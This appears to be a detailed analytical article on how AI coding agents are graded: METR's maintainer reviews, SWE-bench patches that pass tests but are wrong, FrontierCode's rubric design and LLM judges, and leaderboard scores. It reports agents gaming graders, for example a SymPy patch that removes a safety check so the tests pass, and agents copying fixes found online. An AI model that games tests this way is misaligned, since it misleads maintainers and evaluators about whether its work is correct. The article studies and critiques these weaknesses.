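| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Maintainers accepted many more patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they also found more that passed the tests without fixing the issue. A weaker model fails the tests on most tasks, so it has fewer passing patches that could turn out to be wrong.

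Claude Opus 4 passed the grader more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its patches. According to METR, many attempts that would previously have failed the tests now worked, and maintainers rejected them only for code quality.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, had only three more patches pass the grader than Opus 4 did, and METR says the improvement was mostly in code quality. If so, failures of core functionality can't have fallen much, and METR's description doesn't support LeadDev's report that models like Sonnet 4.5 have largely moved past them.

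GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models. It was the second-best of the five models by the grader's standard, but by the maintainers' standard its time horizon was as short as that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the previous year. The horizons are rough estimates. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 looked equal on their benchmark scores, but a maintainer might well have rated GPT-5 lower.

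### Wrong code that the tests missed

This evidence doesn't necessarily show that the code works and maintainers are fussy. Simon Ritter of Azul came close to that conclusion in LeadDev, where he observed that maintainers rarely said they rejected a patch for breaking other code. He took this as a sign that passing patches work for the project.

The Decoder reported that many rejections were for basic functional errors. On Hacker News, a commenter called kqr estimated by eye from METR's chart that about a quarter of the passing patches didn't solve the problem they were meant to solve. If that is about right, failures of core functionality account for roughly two in five rejections.

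Two groups of researchers have looked for such failures by running extra tests on patches that had already passed SWE-bench. Neither relied on maintainers' opinions, so their results help check whether METR's reviewers were finding real bugs.

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) studied patches that three AI coding tools wrote for SWE-bench Verified. They first ran all of each project's test files, whereas SWE-bench's grader runs only the files that the human contributor edited. On average, 7.8% of the patches that had passed the grader failed the full set of tests. This step alone lowered the tools' scores by 4.5 percentage points.

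They then looked for bugs that none of the project's tests would catch. They gave a language model the AI's patch, the golden patch and the surrounding code, and asked it to write tests that one patch would pass and the other would fail. For 29.6% of the passing patches, it wrote at least one such test.

A patch can behave differently from the human fix and still be correct, because an issue often allows more than one solution. The researchers therefore examined a sample of 77 such patches by hand. Nearly half implemented much the same idea as the human fix with slightly different results, and about a quarter changed more of the program's behaviour than the human fix did. The researchers judged 22 of the 77 to be certainly incorrect. Combining this with the failures from the first step, they estimated that 11% of passing patches are wrong, which inflates the tools' scores by a little over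 six points.

One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, the algebra library. SymPy does not allow a point in the plane to have imaginary coordinates. A user found that when automatic evaluation was off, SymPy also rejected ordinary points such as (1, 2), with an error about imaginary coordinates. The human fix corrected the check so that it recognised imaginary numbers whether evaluation was on or off. The AI's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off. The user's example then worked and the tests passed, but with evaluation off, SymPy would also accept points that had imaginary coordinates.

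A maintainer could reasonably put this patch in either of METR's serious categories, since it doesn't repair the faulty check and also removes a safeguard. A maintainer could also miss these problems. Wang and colleagues say they had to look up how two other functions worked before they could tell whether the patch was right. METR's maintainers may have accepted some patches like this one.

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method on a larger set of AI agents. A language model found where new tests belonged in each project and wrote them. Whenever an AI's patch and the golden patch gave different results, two researchers checked by hand whether the original tests were at fault. They found inadequate tests in 26 of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, about 5%. Agents had submitted 584 passing patches for those 26 tasks, and 92 of the patches (15.7%) were wrong.

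Their main example comes from seaborn, a library for drawing charts. The issue was a request to make a curve-fitting function handle missing data. The project's test removed values from both the x and y columns. One agent's patch dropped the missing values from each column separately and raised an error if the two columns then had different lengths. In the test the lengths matched, so the patch passed. But the function stopped with an error when a value was missing from x alone, which must be one of the most common cases in practice.

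The researchers also found errors in how the grader read test results. Some Django tests had log entries that ran over two lines, and the grader treated the second line as the test's name. Such errors affected the test lists for 271 of the 500 tasks. Fixing them revealed 79 wrong patches that the grader had passed. Together, the new tests and the repaired grader exposed 169 wrong patches in SWE-bench Verified and changed the ranking of about a quarter of its leaderboard entries.

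These studies can find only the bugs that their generated tests trigger, so their counts are probably too low. OpenAI saw a similar pattern when it audited another coding benchmark. Human reviewers flagged 9.4% of the benchmark for tests with too little coverage, while a pipeline of AI agents flagged only 4.1%.

Of the 92 wrong patches that Yu and colleagues found with new tests, 76 were for Django or SymPy, and METR had no maintainers from either project. Many were bound to be for Django, which supplies nearly half of the benchmark's tasks, but the result provides little evidence about how good the tests are in scikit-learn, Sphinx or pytest, where METR's maintainers came from.

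With those reservations, the estimate of 11% from Wang and colleagues is a cautious lower figure to compare with kqr's quarter. If 11 of every 100 passing patches are wrong and maintainers reject 63, wrong code accounts for about one rejection in six, compared with two in five using kqr's figure. The maintainers may have counted incomplete or misplaced fixes that no test would expose, and some of their complaints may have been mistaken, since they rejected about a third of the golden patches too. Either way, bugs explain a substantial part of the gap between the grader and the maintainers, and complaints about quality probably explain more of it.

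Work by Wang and colleagues also weakens Ritter's argument. They found that 7.8% of passing patches fail tests elsewhere in the same project. METR's maintainers couldn't run those tests, which may partly explain why they rarely reported broken code.

### METR's earlier study, with tests and documentation included

METR's August 2025 study gives a fuller count of defects because METR staff checked each patch for five kinds of problem and could record several.

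The 18 tasks came from METR's trial of how AI tools affect experienced open-source developers, which found that the developers worked more slowly with AI. Fifteen tasks were from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library of eight million lines, and three were from hypothesis, a Python testing tool of about 100,000 lines. Human developers took between 20 minutes and four hours on each task, with an average of 1.3 hours. METR chose issues whose human fix included tests, and checked that each issue gave an agent enough information to solve it.

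A fairly basic agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the tasks without seeing those tests. In 38% of attempts (±19 percentage points), its patch passed all of them. METR excluded attempts in which the agent had found the human fix on GitHub. The staff then picked one attempt per task at random and had time to review 15, four of which had passed the tests. They judged none of the 15 mergeable without changes.

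METR reports the defects as percentages, which correspond to these counts:

| Problem | Patches that failed the tests | Patches that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or incorrect | 11 of 11 | 1 of 4 |
| Inadequate tests | 10 of 11 | 4 of 4 |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 8 of 9 | 3 of 4 |
| Formatting, linting or type errors | 8 of 11 | 3 of 4 |
| Other code quality problems | 7 of 11 | 2 of 4 |

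(Two tasks didn't need documentation.) Every patch had at least three of the five problems, nine had at least four, and three had all five. Except for core functionality, the patches that passed the tests were about as likely to have each problem as those that failed. Four patches are far too few to be sure, but nothing here suggests that passing the tests went with better documentation or tidier code.

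One task was to write a function that cuts text without splitting characters such as emoji, which a computer may store as several units. The project had 26 tests for it, and METR found the agent's version functionally identical to the human one. But the agent's code was longer, included unnecessary checks, and counted the characters with new code although the library already had a function for that. The patch also had inadequate tests and documentation, as well as formatting problems. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to make it mergeable.

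Another task, a function that runs a given operation on each item in a list, shows why a difference in behaviour can be hard to judge. The agent's version returned the list at the end, while the human version returned nothing. Only the agent's version skipped empty slots. The instructions didn't settle either point, and the tests didn't cover them. METR's reviewer wasn't sure which behaviour was right, and counted the core functionality as correct.

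METR estimated that this patch would take 30 minutes to repair, most likely because of its missing tests, poor documentation and formatting. It estimated only 20 minutes for a patch to the hypothesis library that had failed two of its tests, so a patch that fails the tests can be closer to finished than one that passes. The agent's short fix for hypothesis overlooked settings a user might have registered by hand, and the human version handled them with only a few more lines.

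METR estimated that the 15 patches would take an average of 42 minutes each to repair, and that the four that had passed the tests would take an average of 26 minutes. The 26 minutes is about a third of the 1.3 hours that the original developers needed on average. METR calls these estimates very rough because its own staff, not the projects' developers, made them by comparing each patch with the human fix.

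The results also depend on the projects. Both are large and mature, with hundreds of contributors and high standards for documentation and formatting. METR points out that a lot of software has no such requirements, and an agent might do better there.

In this study, METR prompted the agent to run any linting steps the project had, yet 11 of the 15 patches still had formatting, linting or type errors. METR also told it to test its work and include any test code in the pull request, but 14 of the 15 patches had inadequate tests. The prompt didn't mention documentation. General instructions evidently weren't enough for this model. METR suggests that project-specific prompts with good examples might do better, but it didn't try them.

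Training may be part of the cause. AI companies increasingly train models by scoring their output with a program, such as a set of tests. METR suggests that this would make models better at what a program can check than at things like clear documentation, which is hard to test automatically. If so, the gap could shrink as companies find ways to reward quality, perhaps by having another language model grade it. METR saw the agent make decent, if incomplete, progress on these hard-to-test requirements. The later improvement in code quality from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 is also some evidence that the problem isn't permanent.

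### Why missing tests don't appear in the March results

Inadequate tests were the most common defect in the August 2025 results. They do not appear in the March 2026 results because METR told those maintainers to ignore the projects' test requirements. The list of rejection reasons also had no entry for missing tests, so a maintainer who rejected a patch that lacked tests had to give another reason.

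Maintainers in the later study also had more trouble finding formatting errors because they had no linter. The August reviewers treated formatting and documentation as separate problems, while the March form had no entry for either. A maintainer who cared about them would probably have chosen "code quality". That category is therefore broader than its name suggests, but it still leaves out linter checks, which real projects often enforce.

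The maintainers in March followed a more lenient rule that ignored missing tests. Under that rule, METR's August reviewers would still have rejected all 15 patches in their study. Each patch had at least three problems, so each would still have had at least two. For the four that passed the human-written tests, the remaining problems were mostly poor documentation and formatting errors.

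## How FrontierCode decides whether a patch is mergeable

The maintainers in METR's March study ignored missing tests and had no linter, although real projects usually require both tests and linting. FrontierCode covers both. For each task, maintainers list in advance what would make a patch mergeable. Programs and a language model, rather than the maintainers, then check every AI agent's patch against that list.

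This makes it cheap to grade a new model, whereas METR would have to hire its maintainers again. The drawback is that maintainers have to predict their objections before seeing the patch. Someone reading a finished patch can object to a fault they had not anticipated, or accept an odd choice because it works well.

### Writing a task

The 150 launch tasks come from 36 open-source projects. The task writers include the technical lead of Celery, which runs background jobs for Python programs, and a core maintainer of the team chat software Mattermost. Lu and colleagues say that each task took more than 40 hours to create.

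A script turned merged pull requests into SWE-bench tasks. FrontierCode's maintainers chose their tasks by hand, some from chains of related pull requests and some from freeform requests, so a FrontierCode task doesn't always match a single merged change.

One task comes from jsonschema, a C++ program that prints warnings from various places in its code. The agent has to write one function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it for all of them. The function must add the prefix "warning:" itself and always print to standard error, the channel for error messages, whether or not the user has asked for detailed output.

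Along with this description, the agent gets the project's guidelines on testing, formatting and style. For jsonschema, they give the command that compiles and formats the code, and require the agent to add or edit tests unless existing ones clearly cover the change. They also specify which testing tools to use and where to register a new test. Many projects already keep instructions like these for coding agents in a file called AGENTS.md. A FrontierCode agent that skips the tests for this task has therefore ignored an instruction, which was not true of the agents in METR's March study.

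FrontierCode's task descriptions are about a third as long as SWE-Bench Pro's, which include lists of requirements. Lu and colleagues want the agent to work out what the maintainer intends from the context a human contributor would have. In its post on version 2.0, Cognition contrasts this approach with a task from Terminal-Bench 4.0, another benchmark for AI agents. That task's prompt lists which features to leave out and requires the result to run at least 5,000 times faster than the original.

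Short prompts are closer to what users write, but they make more of the grade depend on requirements the prompt doesn't state. Version 2.0, for example, has criteria for thoroughness. If the prompt describes a bug in one piece of code and a parallel piece has the same bug, the agent should fix both. Most maintainers would probably want that, but in other cases it's harder to tell whether an agent missed the intention or read a vague request differently.

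### The six things graded

Lu and colleagues grade each patch on six qualities, using a different kind of check for most of them.

| Quality | How FrontierCode checks it | The patch satisfies the check if |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: does it solve the problem? | A program adds hidden tests to the project and runs them. For complex tasks, a language model first adapts the tests or the code | every test passes |
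| Regressions: does it break anything else? | A program runs a command in the project | the command finishes without an error |
| Build and style checks | A program runs a command, such as the project's build or linter | the command finishes without an error |
| Tests: do the agent's own tests capture the desired behaviour? | A program runs them on the old code | they fail |
| Scope: does it change only what it needs to? | A program checks which files changed and by how much. Sometimes a language model checks where the changes are | the changes stay within set limits |
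| Code quality: is it readable, well designed and in keeping with the project? | A language model reads the patch with a written instruction from the task's rubric | the model's rating reaches a set threshold |

The behaviour tests work much like SWE-bench's. The regression check could be more thorough than SWE-bench's, because a FrontierCode author can choose a command that runs all the project's tests.

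A task usually has several criteria for some of these qualities. Shawn Wang, the outside contributor, said there are about 3,000 criteria in total, an average of 20 per task, and that a language model judges about 60% of them. Cognition's policy is to use ordinary tests wherever a program can check a criterion, and to have the language model judge more subjective qualities, such as whether the code is idiomatic or follows the project's preferred structure.

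### Running the agent's tests on the old code

A test that always passes is worthless, but a project's automated checks won't flag it. FrontierCode catches such tests by running the agent's tests on the code from before the change. The bug is still there, so a test that checks for it should fail. Cognition calls this a reverse-classical criterion.

SWE-bench's fail-to-pass tests use the same logic, but FrontierCode applies it to the tests the agent writes. In METR's August 2025 study, staff had to read each patch to check whether its tests were adequate. A program can now do part of that work.

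Requiring a test to fail on the old code is only a partial check, because the test can fail for the wrong reason. Any C++ test that calls `LOG_WARNING()` will fail there, even if it checks nothing, because the function doesn't exist yet and the test won't compile. The method works better for bug fixes, where the old code runs and gives a wrong answer. It doesn't suit changes that tidy the code without altering what it does, because good tests for those changes should pass both before and after. A test that demands the wrong behaviour may also fail on the old code, so authors need other criteria to catch that mistake.

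### Limits on files, size and location

Reviewers dislike patches that wander into unrelated code, because they have to read every changed line and work out whether it matters. Scope criteria set three kinds of limit:

- on files: which ones the agent may change, which it must leave alone and which it must delete;
- on size: how many lines or files may change, and how much longer the code may become;
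- on location: whether the changes stay in a particular part of a file, such as one function, which a language model judges.

Size limits catch some problems that no behaviour test can. A limit of 300 lines, for example, would have rejected the 480 lines that GPT-5.4 wrote for the Hacker News user cornstalks and accepted the user's own shorter version. But the task's author has to choose the limit before seeing what agents write, and a tight limit could fail a sound patch that is long because it handles more cases.

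### Adapting the tests to the patch

Suppose a maintainer asks for a function that saves a table to a file but doesn't say what to call it. If the maintainer's tests call `export_table` and the agent names its function `save_table`, every test fails even though the code works. The scikit-learn task with the exact warning text had this problem when it was part of SWE-bench.

Earlier benchmarks avoided this problem by dropping such tasks or telling the model which names to use. Cognition built a tool called mutagent, which uses a language model to edit the tests to fit the agent's choices, so that they call `save_table` instead. It can also edit the project's code to fit the tests. The adapted tests then run as usual.

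This lets maintainers set open-ended tasks and still run real tests on the results, a considerable advantage over the older methods. But the language model might edit too much. It could loosen a test until a faulty patch passes, or repair the agent's bug while adjusting the code. The tests still run mechanically, but a language model has influenced what they check. Lu and colleagues describe the edits as surgical, but they don't report how often the edits turn a failure into a pass, or how often a person who examined those cases agreed.

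### Blockers, passes and scores

The maintainer decides how much weight each criterion carries and whether it is a blocker, meaning that failing it would stop a merge in a real review. The most obvious blocker is whether the code works, but a maintainer can also make speed or scope a blocker. Failing other criteria, such as readability or type safety (whether the code is careful about what kind of data it handles), wouldn't necessarily stop a merge.

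A patch passes if it meets every blocker. Its score is:

- 0, if it fails any blocker;
- otherwise, the total weight of the criteria it satisfies ÷ the total weight of all the criteria.

The division is an inference. Lu and colleagues describe the score only as a "weighted aggregate" of the criteria a patch satisfies, but they report scores as percentages and mention solutions scoring from 0 to 100%. Scale Labs, part of the company behind SWE-Bench Pro, describes a similar grader whose weighted total falls between 0 and 1. Lu and colleagues' wording also suggests that blockers count towards the weight along with the other criteria.

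Suppose a task's criteria have a total weight of 20, of which blockers make up 12. A patch that meets all the blockers and other criteria with a total weight of 5 scores 17/20, or 85%. A patch that meets everything except one blocker with a weight of 1 scores zero instead of 95%.

Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that each model attempts each task five times and its score is the average. (Version 1.1 also gives zero to an attempt in which the model looked up the solution online.) If three attempts score 85% and two fail a blocker, the pass rate is 60% and the score is 51%. The score can never be higher than the pass rate, because a failed attempt gets zero and a passing one gets at most 100%. So a FrontierCode score of 50% doesn't mean that half the patches were mergeable. The pass rate is more comparable to the share of patches that METR's maintainers accepted.

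A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, so results depend heavily on the number of blockers. An agent that passes each blocker 95% of the time, independently of the others, will pass a task with 10 blockers about 60% of the time, but a task with 14 only about 49% of the time. Cognition reports a similar increase in version 2.0, whose tasks have 43% more blockers. The real effect would be smaller, because an agent that fails one blocker is probably more likely to fail others. Still, a drop in score between two versions doesn't necessarily mean that the tasks became harder to solve.

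The rule can also be more lenient than a real review. A maintainer might send back a patch with eight small style problems even if none would matter alone, but FrontierCode passes that patch with a reduced score.

Readers also can't tell from the score alone what went wrong. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on the quality of AI-written code, finds that FrontierCode comes closest to measuring maintainability among the measures that AI companies report. But the score includes correctness as well as maintainability, so a zero can mean that the program crashed or that a maintainer disliked how the agent had structured working code.

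### A working patch that fails

The jsonschema task is a good example of a patch that works and gets zero. Some of the project's warnings run over several lines. One blocker says that the whole message must go through `LOG_WARNING()`, roughly like this:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n"
              << "Second line\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8, the top model at launch, consistently wrote something closer to this:

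```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n";
std::cerr << "Second line\n";
```

In C++, `std::cerr` and `LOG_WARNING()` both print to standard error, so users see the same message either way. Any test of the program's output would give both versions the same result.

Andrew He, a founding engineer at Cognition who reviewed the models' work on this task, objects that Opus's code assumes `LOG_WARNING()` and `std::cerr` will always be the same stream. If a maintainer later changed the function to write warnings to a file, the first line of each multi-line warning would go to the file, but the rest would still appear on the screen. Someone would then have to search the code for the lines that still write to `std::cerr`, which is the kind of work the single function was meant to avoid. The description also asked for the function to handle all warning logs, and that includes every line of a multi-line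 warning.

The agent's choice is defensible, though. The description says that warnings always go to standard error, so the agent could treat that as settled. Only the first line of each message begins with "warning:", and the agent replaced the code that printed it. Calling `LOG_WARNING()` again for the second line would have printed the prefix twice. Chaining the lines together avoids this, but neither the description nor the guidelines mention multi-line messages. The agent's code causes a problem only if the project later sends warnings somewhere else, which may never happen.

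The maintainer's side seems stronger. The request was to put all warning output in one place, Opus's patch left some of it outside, and a careful reviewer would probably want that fixed before merging. But zero is a harsh grade for a patch that needs a few small edits, and a patch that doesn't compile gets the same grade. METR's maintainers could reject a patch and also record that it was 90% of the way to mergeable, while FrontierCode's score doesn't show how close a patch came if it fails a blocker. Opus's patch would have been useful to a team whose developers were happy to make those edits themselves.

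### How Cognition checks the criteria

Lu and colleagues explain that a bad test is fairly easy to fix, because each patch is either right or wrong and a developer can look at what the test let through. Criteria about quality are harder. Two patches can both work and still deserve different scores, so the only way to check the criteria is to compare several patches and see whether the better ones come out ahead. Each task goes through these steps:

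1. The author goes over the criteria one at a time and writes down the reason for each.
2. The author pretends to be a lazy or dishonest programmer and tries to pass with a patch that is deliberately wrong or incomplete. Cognition also has Devin, its own coding agent, look for new ways to cheat.
3. The author writes a correct solution that differs from the reference solution, the task's model answer. If it fails, the criteria are too narrow.
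4. The author writes four different solutions aimed at scores between 0 and 100%, to check that the criteria can tell them apart.
5. An experienced contributor reviews the task over several rounds, and then a Cognition researcher gives it a final review with both of them. Any reviewer can send it back, and most tasks go through more than one revision.

SWE-bench's tasks received much less care. The attempts to cheat directly address a weakness that Wang, Pradel and Liu found in SWE-bench, where a patch for SymPy made the user's example work by skipping a safety check. An author trying to cheat might well have thought of this shortcut.

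However, the same person writes the criteria and most of the patches that test them. If the four solutions score as planned, the criteria match that person's opinion, but another maintainer of the same project might rank the solutions differently. Writing an alternative solution has a similar limitation. An author who considers Opus's version of the warnings unacceptable won't count it as a valid alternative, so its failure won't prompt anyone to loosen the criterion.

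The best check is that Cognition's researchers solve a random selection of tasks they didn't write, to see whether the instructions are clear and the grading is fair. Lu and colleagues don't report how often these solutions passed on the first attempt, which would be useful to know.

### One group's taste

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that designing a rubric is subjective. The Context's *FrontierCode* (2026), a commentary on the launch, argues that the quality control makes these judgments more consistent but not objective. Different maintainers or projects would lead to different blockers and weights. Simon Ritter made much the same complaint about METR's study, telling LeadDev that good or bad style "comes down to the maintainer's opinion".

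FrontierCode's results depend on maintainers' taste, but so do decisions to merge. A patch to jsonschema has to satisfy jsonschema's maintainers, even if another project would have accepted it. If the benchmark aims to predict what maintainers would merge, their taste is part of what it should measure. The Context accepts this up to a point, and rejects one reader's view that code quality can't be measured in AI output because people can't agree on it for human code. It advises reading the score as these maintainers' judgment about their own projects, which seems right.

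A more serious worry is that the criteria may not match what those maintainers would do. Cognition's researchers have a say in every task, and Cognition has a stake in the results because it trains its own coding models. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertises one of them by its score on FrontierCode 1.1. There's no sign that Cognition tilted the criteria towards its own models, though. SWE-2's score more than halved on version 2.0, while the leading models' scores fell far less.

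The pressure towards strictness may matter more. A benchmark that the best models already pass is little use for comparing them, and Lu and colleagues say they made FrontierCode hard through its quality criteria rather than larger patches. An author who is unsure whether something should be a blocker therefore has a reason to make it one. In a real project, the same maintainer might let it go, because rejecting the patch would mean going without a useful change.

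### A language model as judge

Even if a maintainer writes the right criterion, a language model may apply it wrongly. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models pairs of AI-written code and asked which one a developer had preferred. Guessing would be right half the time. The best judges were right 56% to 68% of the time, depending on the kind of task, even after the researchers excluded the many pairs for which a judge changed its answer when they swapped the order.

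Some of this is disagreement about taste. When the researchers had people judge 30 examples of each kind of task, the majority agreed with the original developer's choice between 67% and 83% of the time. But the models also had consistent biases. In code completion, they gave too much weight to whether the code worked and too little to whether it was clear. Clarity is one of the more subjective qualities that Cognition has a language model judge.

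These figures don't apply directly to FrontierCode, because its judge has an easier task. Mittal and colleagues asked for an overall preference, which could be based on anything. A criterion such as "every line of a warning goes through `LOG_WARNING()`" leaves little room for taste, and a model can check it by reading the patch. Scale Labs reports that once a rubric exists, a lightweight model grades with it nearly as well as a leading one. The judges that Mittal and colleagues tested, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, are also old. A broad criterion like "the code is readable" would be closer to what Mittal and colleagues studied, and it is unknown how much FrontierCode's scores depend on such criteria.

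To settle this, someone would need to measure how often maintainers and the language model agree when they apply the same criteria to the same patches. Lu and colleagues don't report this figure, and nobody else seems to have published one. There also seems to be no measure of how often two maintainers of the same project would choose the same blockers.

### A higher standard than the projects used

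Unlike SWE-bench's golden patch, FrontierCode's reference solution usually differs from the change the project merged. According to Cognition, it does so in 60% of the tasks in version 1.0 and 80% of those in version 2.0.

Cognition explains that close review often turned up edge cases that the original pull request had handled badly. In one task, an AI agent auditing the material found a security hole in the project's own code, which Cognition reported to the maintainers. A grader shouldn't reward a model for copying a fault like that. Some of the other differences may be trivial, or may exist because a task combines several pull requests. Cognition's percentages include differences of any size.

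Even so, they make it hard to say that FrontierCode measures what projects merge. The projects merged the original pull requests. If some of those would now fail a blocker, the benchmark applies the standard a maintainer would want after 40 hours thinking about one change, with several colleagues looking for faults. Few pull requests get that much attention. An agent could write a patch as good as the one the project accepted and still score zero.

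By contrast, *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) instructs rubric writers to support any convention a patch must follow with evidence from the user's request, the project's written rules or consistent practice in the surrounding code. The human solution doesn't count as evidence. The paper also reports whether the code does what the user asked separately from how well the agent wrote it. Under these rules, whoever wrote the `LOG_WARNING()` blocker would have had to point to the words "all warning logs" in the request or to similar code elsewhere in jsonschema, and a patch like Opus's would have kept its credit for working.

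Lu and colleagues publish no human baseline for FrontierCode, and none seems to have appeared since. The obvious way to get one would be to grade the original merged pull requests as though an agent had written them. METR did the equivalent with its 47 golden patches. If the original pull requests passed 95% of the time, a model's low pass rate would mostly reflect the model, but if they passed 50% of the time, a good part of it would reflect the strictness of the criteria.

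Outsiders can't easily run this test. Cognition gives companies that build models access to the evaluation but keeps the tasks private so that models can't learn the answers in training. This precaution is sensible, and SWE-bench has suffered without it. The Context points out that it also prevents outside researchers from checking the rubrics, and that a benchmark built on subjective judgment needs such checks more than most. It adds that a member of the team has said the tasks will be released later, which doesn't quite match the launch post. For now, Epoch AI labels FrontierCode 1.1 "Not enough info".

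## What models score on FrontierCode

FrontierCode has no human baseline, so its scores are better for comparing models with each other than for judging how close any of them comes to a competent human contributor. At launch in June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 came first, with 13.4% on the hardest tasks. In late October, Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 45.5% on a new version of the benchmark. The tasks had changed, so the difference between the two scores doesn't measure how much models improved.

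### The launch results

Lu and colleagues sorted the 150 launch tasks into three sets: Extended (all 150), Main (the hardest 100) and Diamond (the hardest 50). Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on Extended, 34.3% on Main and 13.4% on Diamond. Kimi K2.6, the best open-source model, scored 37%, 16% and 3.8%. On Diamond, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.7%.

Main includes Diamond, and Extended includes both, so these scores overlap. Subtracting Diamond from Main gives a score for the rest of Main. Opus's 34.3% on Main is equivalent to full marks on 34.3 of the 100 tasks, and its 13.4% on the 50 Diamond tasks contributes 6.7 of those. That leaves 27.6 for the other 50 tasks, or about 55%. The same method gives a score for the 50 easiest tasks, which are in Extended but not Main.

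| Tasks | Claude Opus 4.8 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest 50 | 87% | 79% |
| Middle 50 | 55% | 28% |
| Hardest 50 | 13% | 4% |

(These are approximate, because a model's best settings may differ from one set to another.)

The two models scored fairly close together on the easiest tasks, but Opus scored more than three times as high as the other model on the hardest. Every model looks very weak if only its Diamond score is quoted, and the Extended scores alone hide most of the difference between them. Lu and colleagues don't explain how they ranked the tasks by difficulty. If they used the models' own results, the Diamond scores are low partly because they selected tasks on which those models did poorly.

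Shawn Wang argues in his newsletter, Latent Space (2026), that in hindsight the third, easier tier of problems shows a huge acceleration in the months before December 2025. If he is right, METR's maintainer study ended just before much of that improvement, as commenters on LessWrong had objected.

The Diamond record lasted less than two weeks. According to *AI Benchmark Update* (2026), a news digest of 20 June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 29.3% on Diamond and 46.3% on Main. By the same subtraction, Fable 5 scored about 16 points higher than Opus 4.8 on the hardest 50 tasks and about eight points higher on the middle 50.

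### Why 13.4% doesn't mean that 86.6% would be rejected

Some readers subtracted Opus's Diamond score from 100% and treated the result as a rejection rate. Hyrax (2026), for example, claimed that 86.6% of AI pull requests fail the merge bar.

Subtracting a FrontierCode score from 100% can overstate the share of unmergeable patches, because patches that pass can also lose marks. Suppose a model attempts a task five times and scores 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8. The pass rate is 40%, but the average score is 1.4/5, or 28%. Subtracting that score from 100% gives 72%, although only 60% of the patches failed.

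The published figure is an average over the five tries. Wang added to the confusion by calling it "pass@5", which usually means the share of tasks a model solves at least once in five tries. By that measure, the example above would be a complete success.

Cognition's headline charts use the score, but the company has also published some pass rates. Cognition (2026) reported in a post on X on 30 June that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 had a score of 53.8% and a pass rate of 57.6% on Extended. Sonnet 5 therefore failed 42.4% of its attempts, rather than the 46.2% you would get by subtracting its score from 100%. Dividing the score by the pass rate shows that the average passing patch earned about 93% of the available marks.

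For Sonnet 5, then, the error is only about four points, because a patch that met every blocker usually met nearly everything else. If Opus 4.8's passing patches on Diamond were equally good, its pass rate there was about 14% and its failure rate about 86%. Hyrax's number is the highest the failure rate could be, and is probably close to the actual rate.

The choice of tasks matters far more. The 86.6% comes from one model on the 50 tasks that Cognition chose as its hardest. On all 150 tasks, the same model scored 51.8%, so it failed at most 48.2% of the time. Even the full set is harder than ordinary maintenance work, and neither number is a rejection rate for AI pull requests in general.

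The 48.2% is close to METR's "roughly half", but it doesn't confirm that result. METR's figure is a share of patches that had already passed a project's tests, while FrontierCode's failures include patches that don't work. The tasks, models and judges also differed.

### Version 1.1 and copied solutions

The projects behind FrontierCode are public, so an agent with internet access may be able to find an existing fix. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how this can happen on another benchmark, where an agent with unrestricted shell access can search the project's history for the fix or download the repaired code.

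FrontierCode 1.1 tries to deal with this without cutting agents off from the internet. According to Epoch AI, the benchmark distinguishes legitimate internet use from consulting a source that contains the solution, and gives zero to any run flagged for the latter. This seems a sensible compromise, because a human contributor would normally read documentation online, but an agent that copies the merged fix has shown only that it can find it. The scores now depend on how accurately runs are flagged, since a model gets undeserved credit if a copied solution is missed and a zero if a legitimate run is flagged by mistake.

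Version 1.1 reports scores only for Main and Extended, so there is no later Diamond score to compare with the 13.4%, the best-known number from the launch.

By September 2026 the leading models were within six points of each other on 1.1 Main. Cognition listed GPT-6 Astra at 53.3%, Claude Fable 5.1 at 50.9%, its own SWE-2 at 50.0%, Grok 4.6 at 48.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 47.5%. Cognition advertised SWE-2 as within a point of Fable 5.1 and 64% cheaper. A one-point difference means very little, because with 100 tasks and five attempts at each, random variation between attempts alone gives a score near 50% a standard error of up to 2.2 points.

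Wang predicted at launch that the best models would pass 80% on Main in less than a year. Nearly five months later, the top score on 1.1 Main was 54.6%. The year isn't over, but Cognition has since moved its public leaderboard to a harder version.

### Version 2.0

Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 on 27 October 2026. Its tasks come from 55% more repositories and now include security patches and performance improvements. Cognition reports that the average reference solution changes 67% more files and 89% more lines of code than in version 1.1, in codebases that are 25% larger. Tasks also have 43% more blockers.

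| Model | 1.1 Main | 2.0 | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | −9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | −10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | −26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | −19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | −21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | −22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | −26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | −24.6 |

The best and worst of these eight models were less than 11 points apart on version 1.1 and are almost 28 points apart on version 2.0. Most of the version 2.0 gap is between the top two models and the other six. Kimi K3, an open-source model, had 81% of the leader's score on the old version and 39% on the new one, so open-source models appear much further behind on version 2.0.

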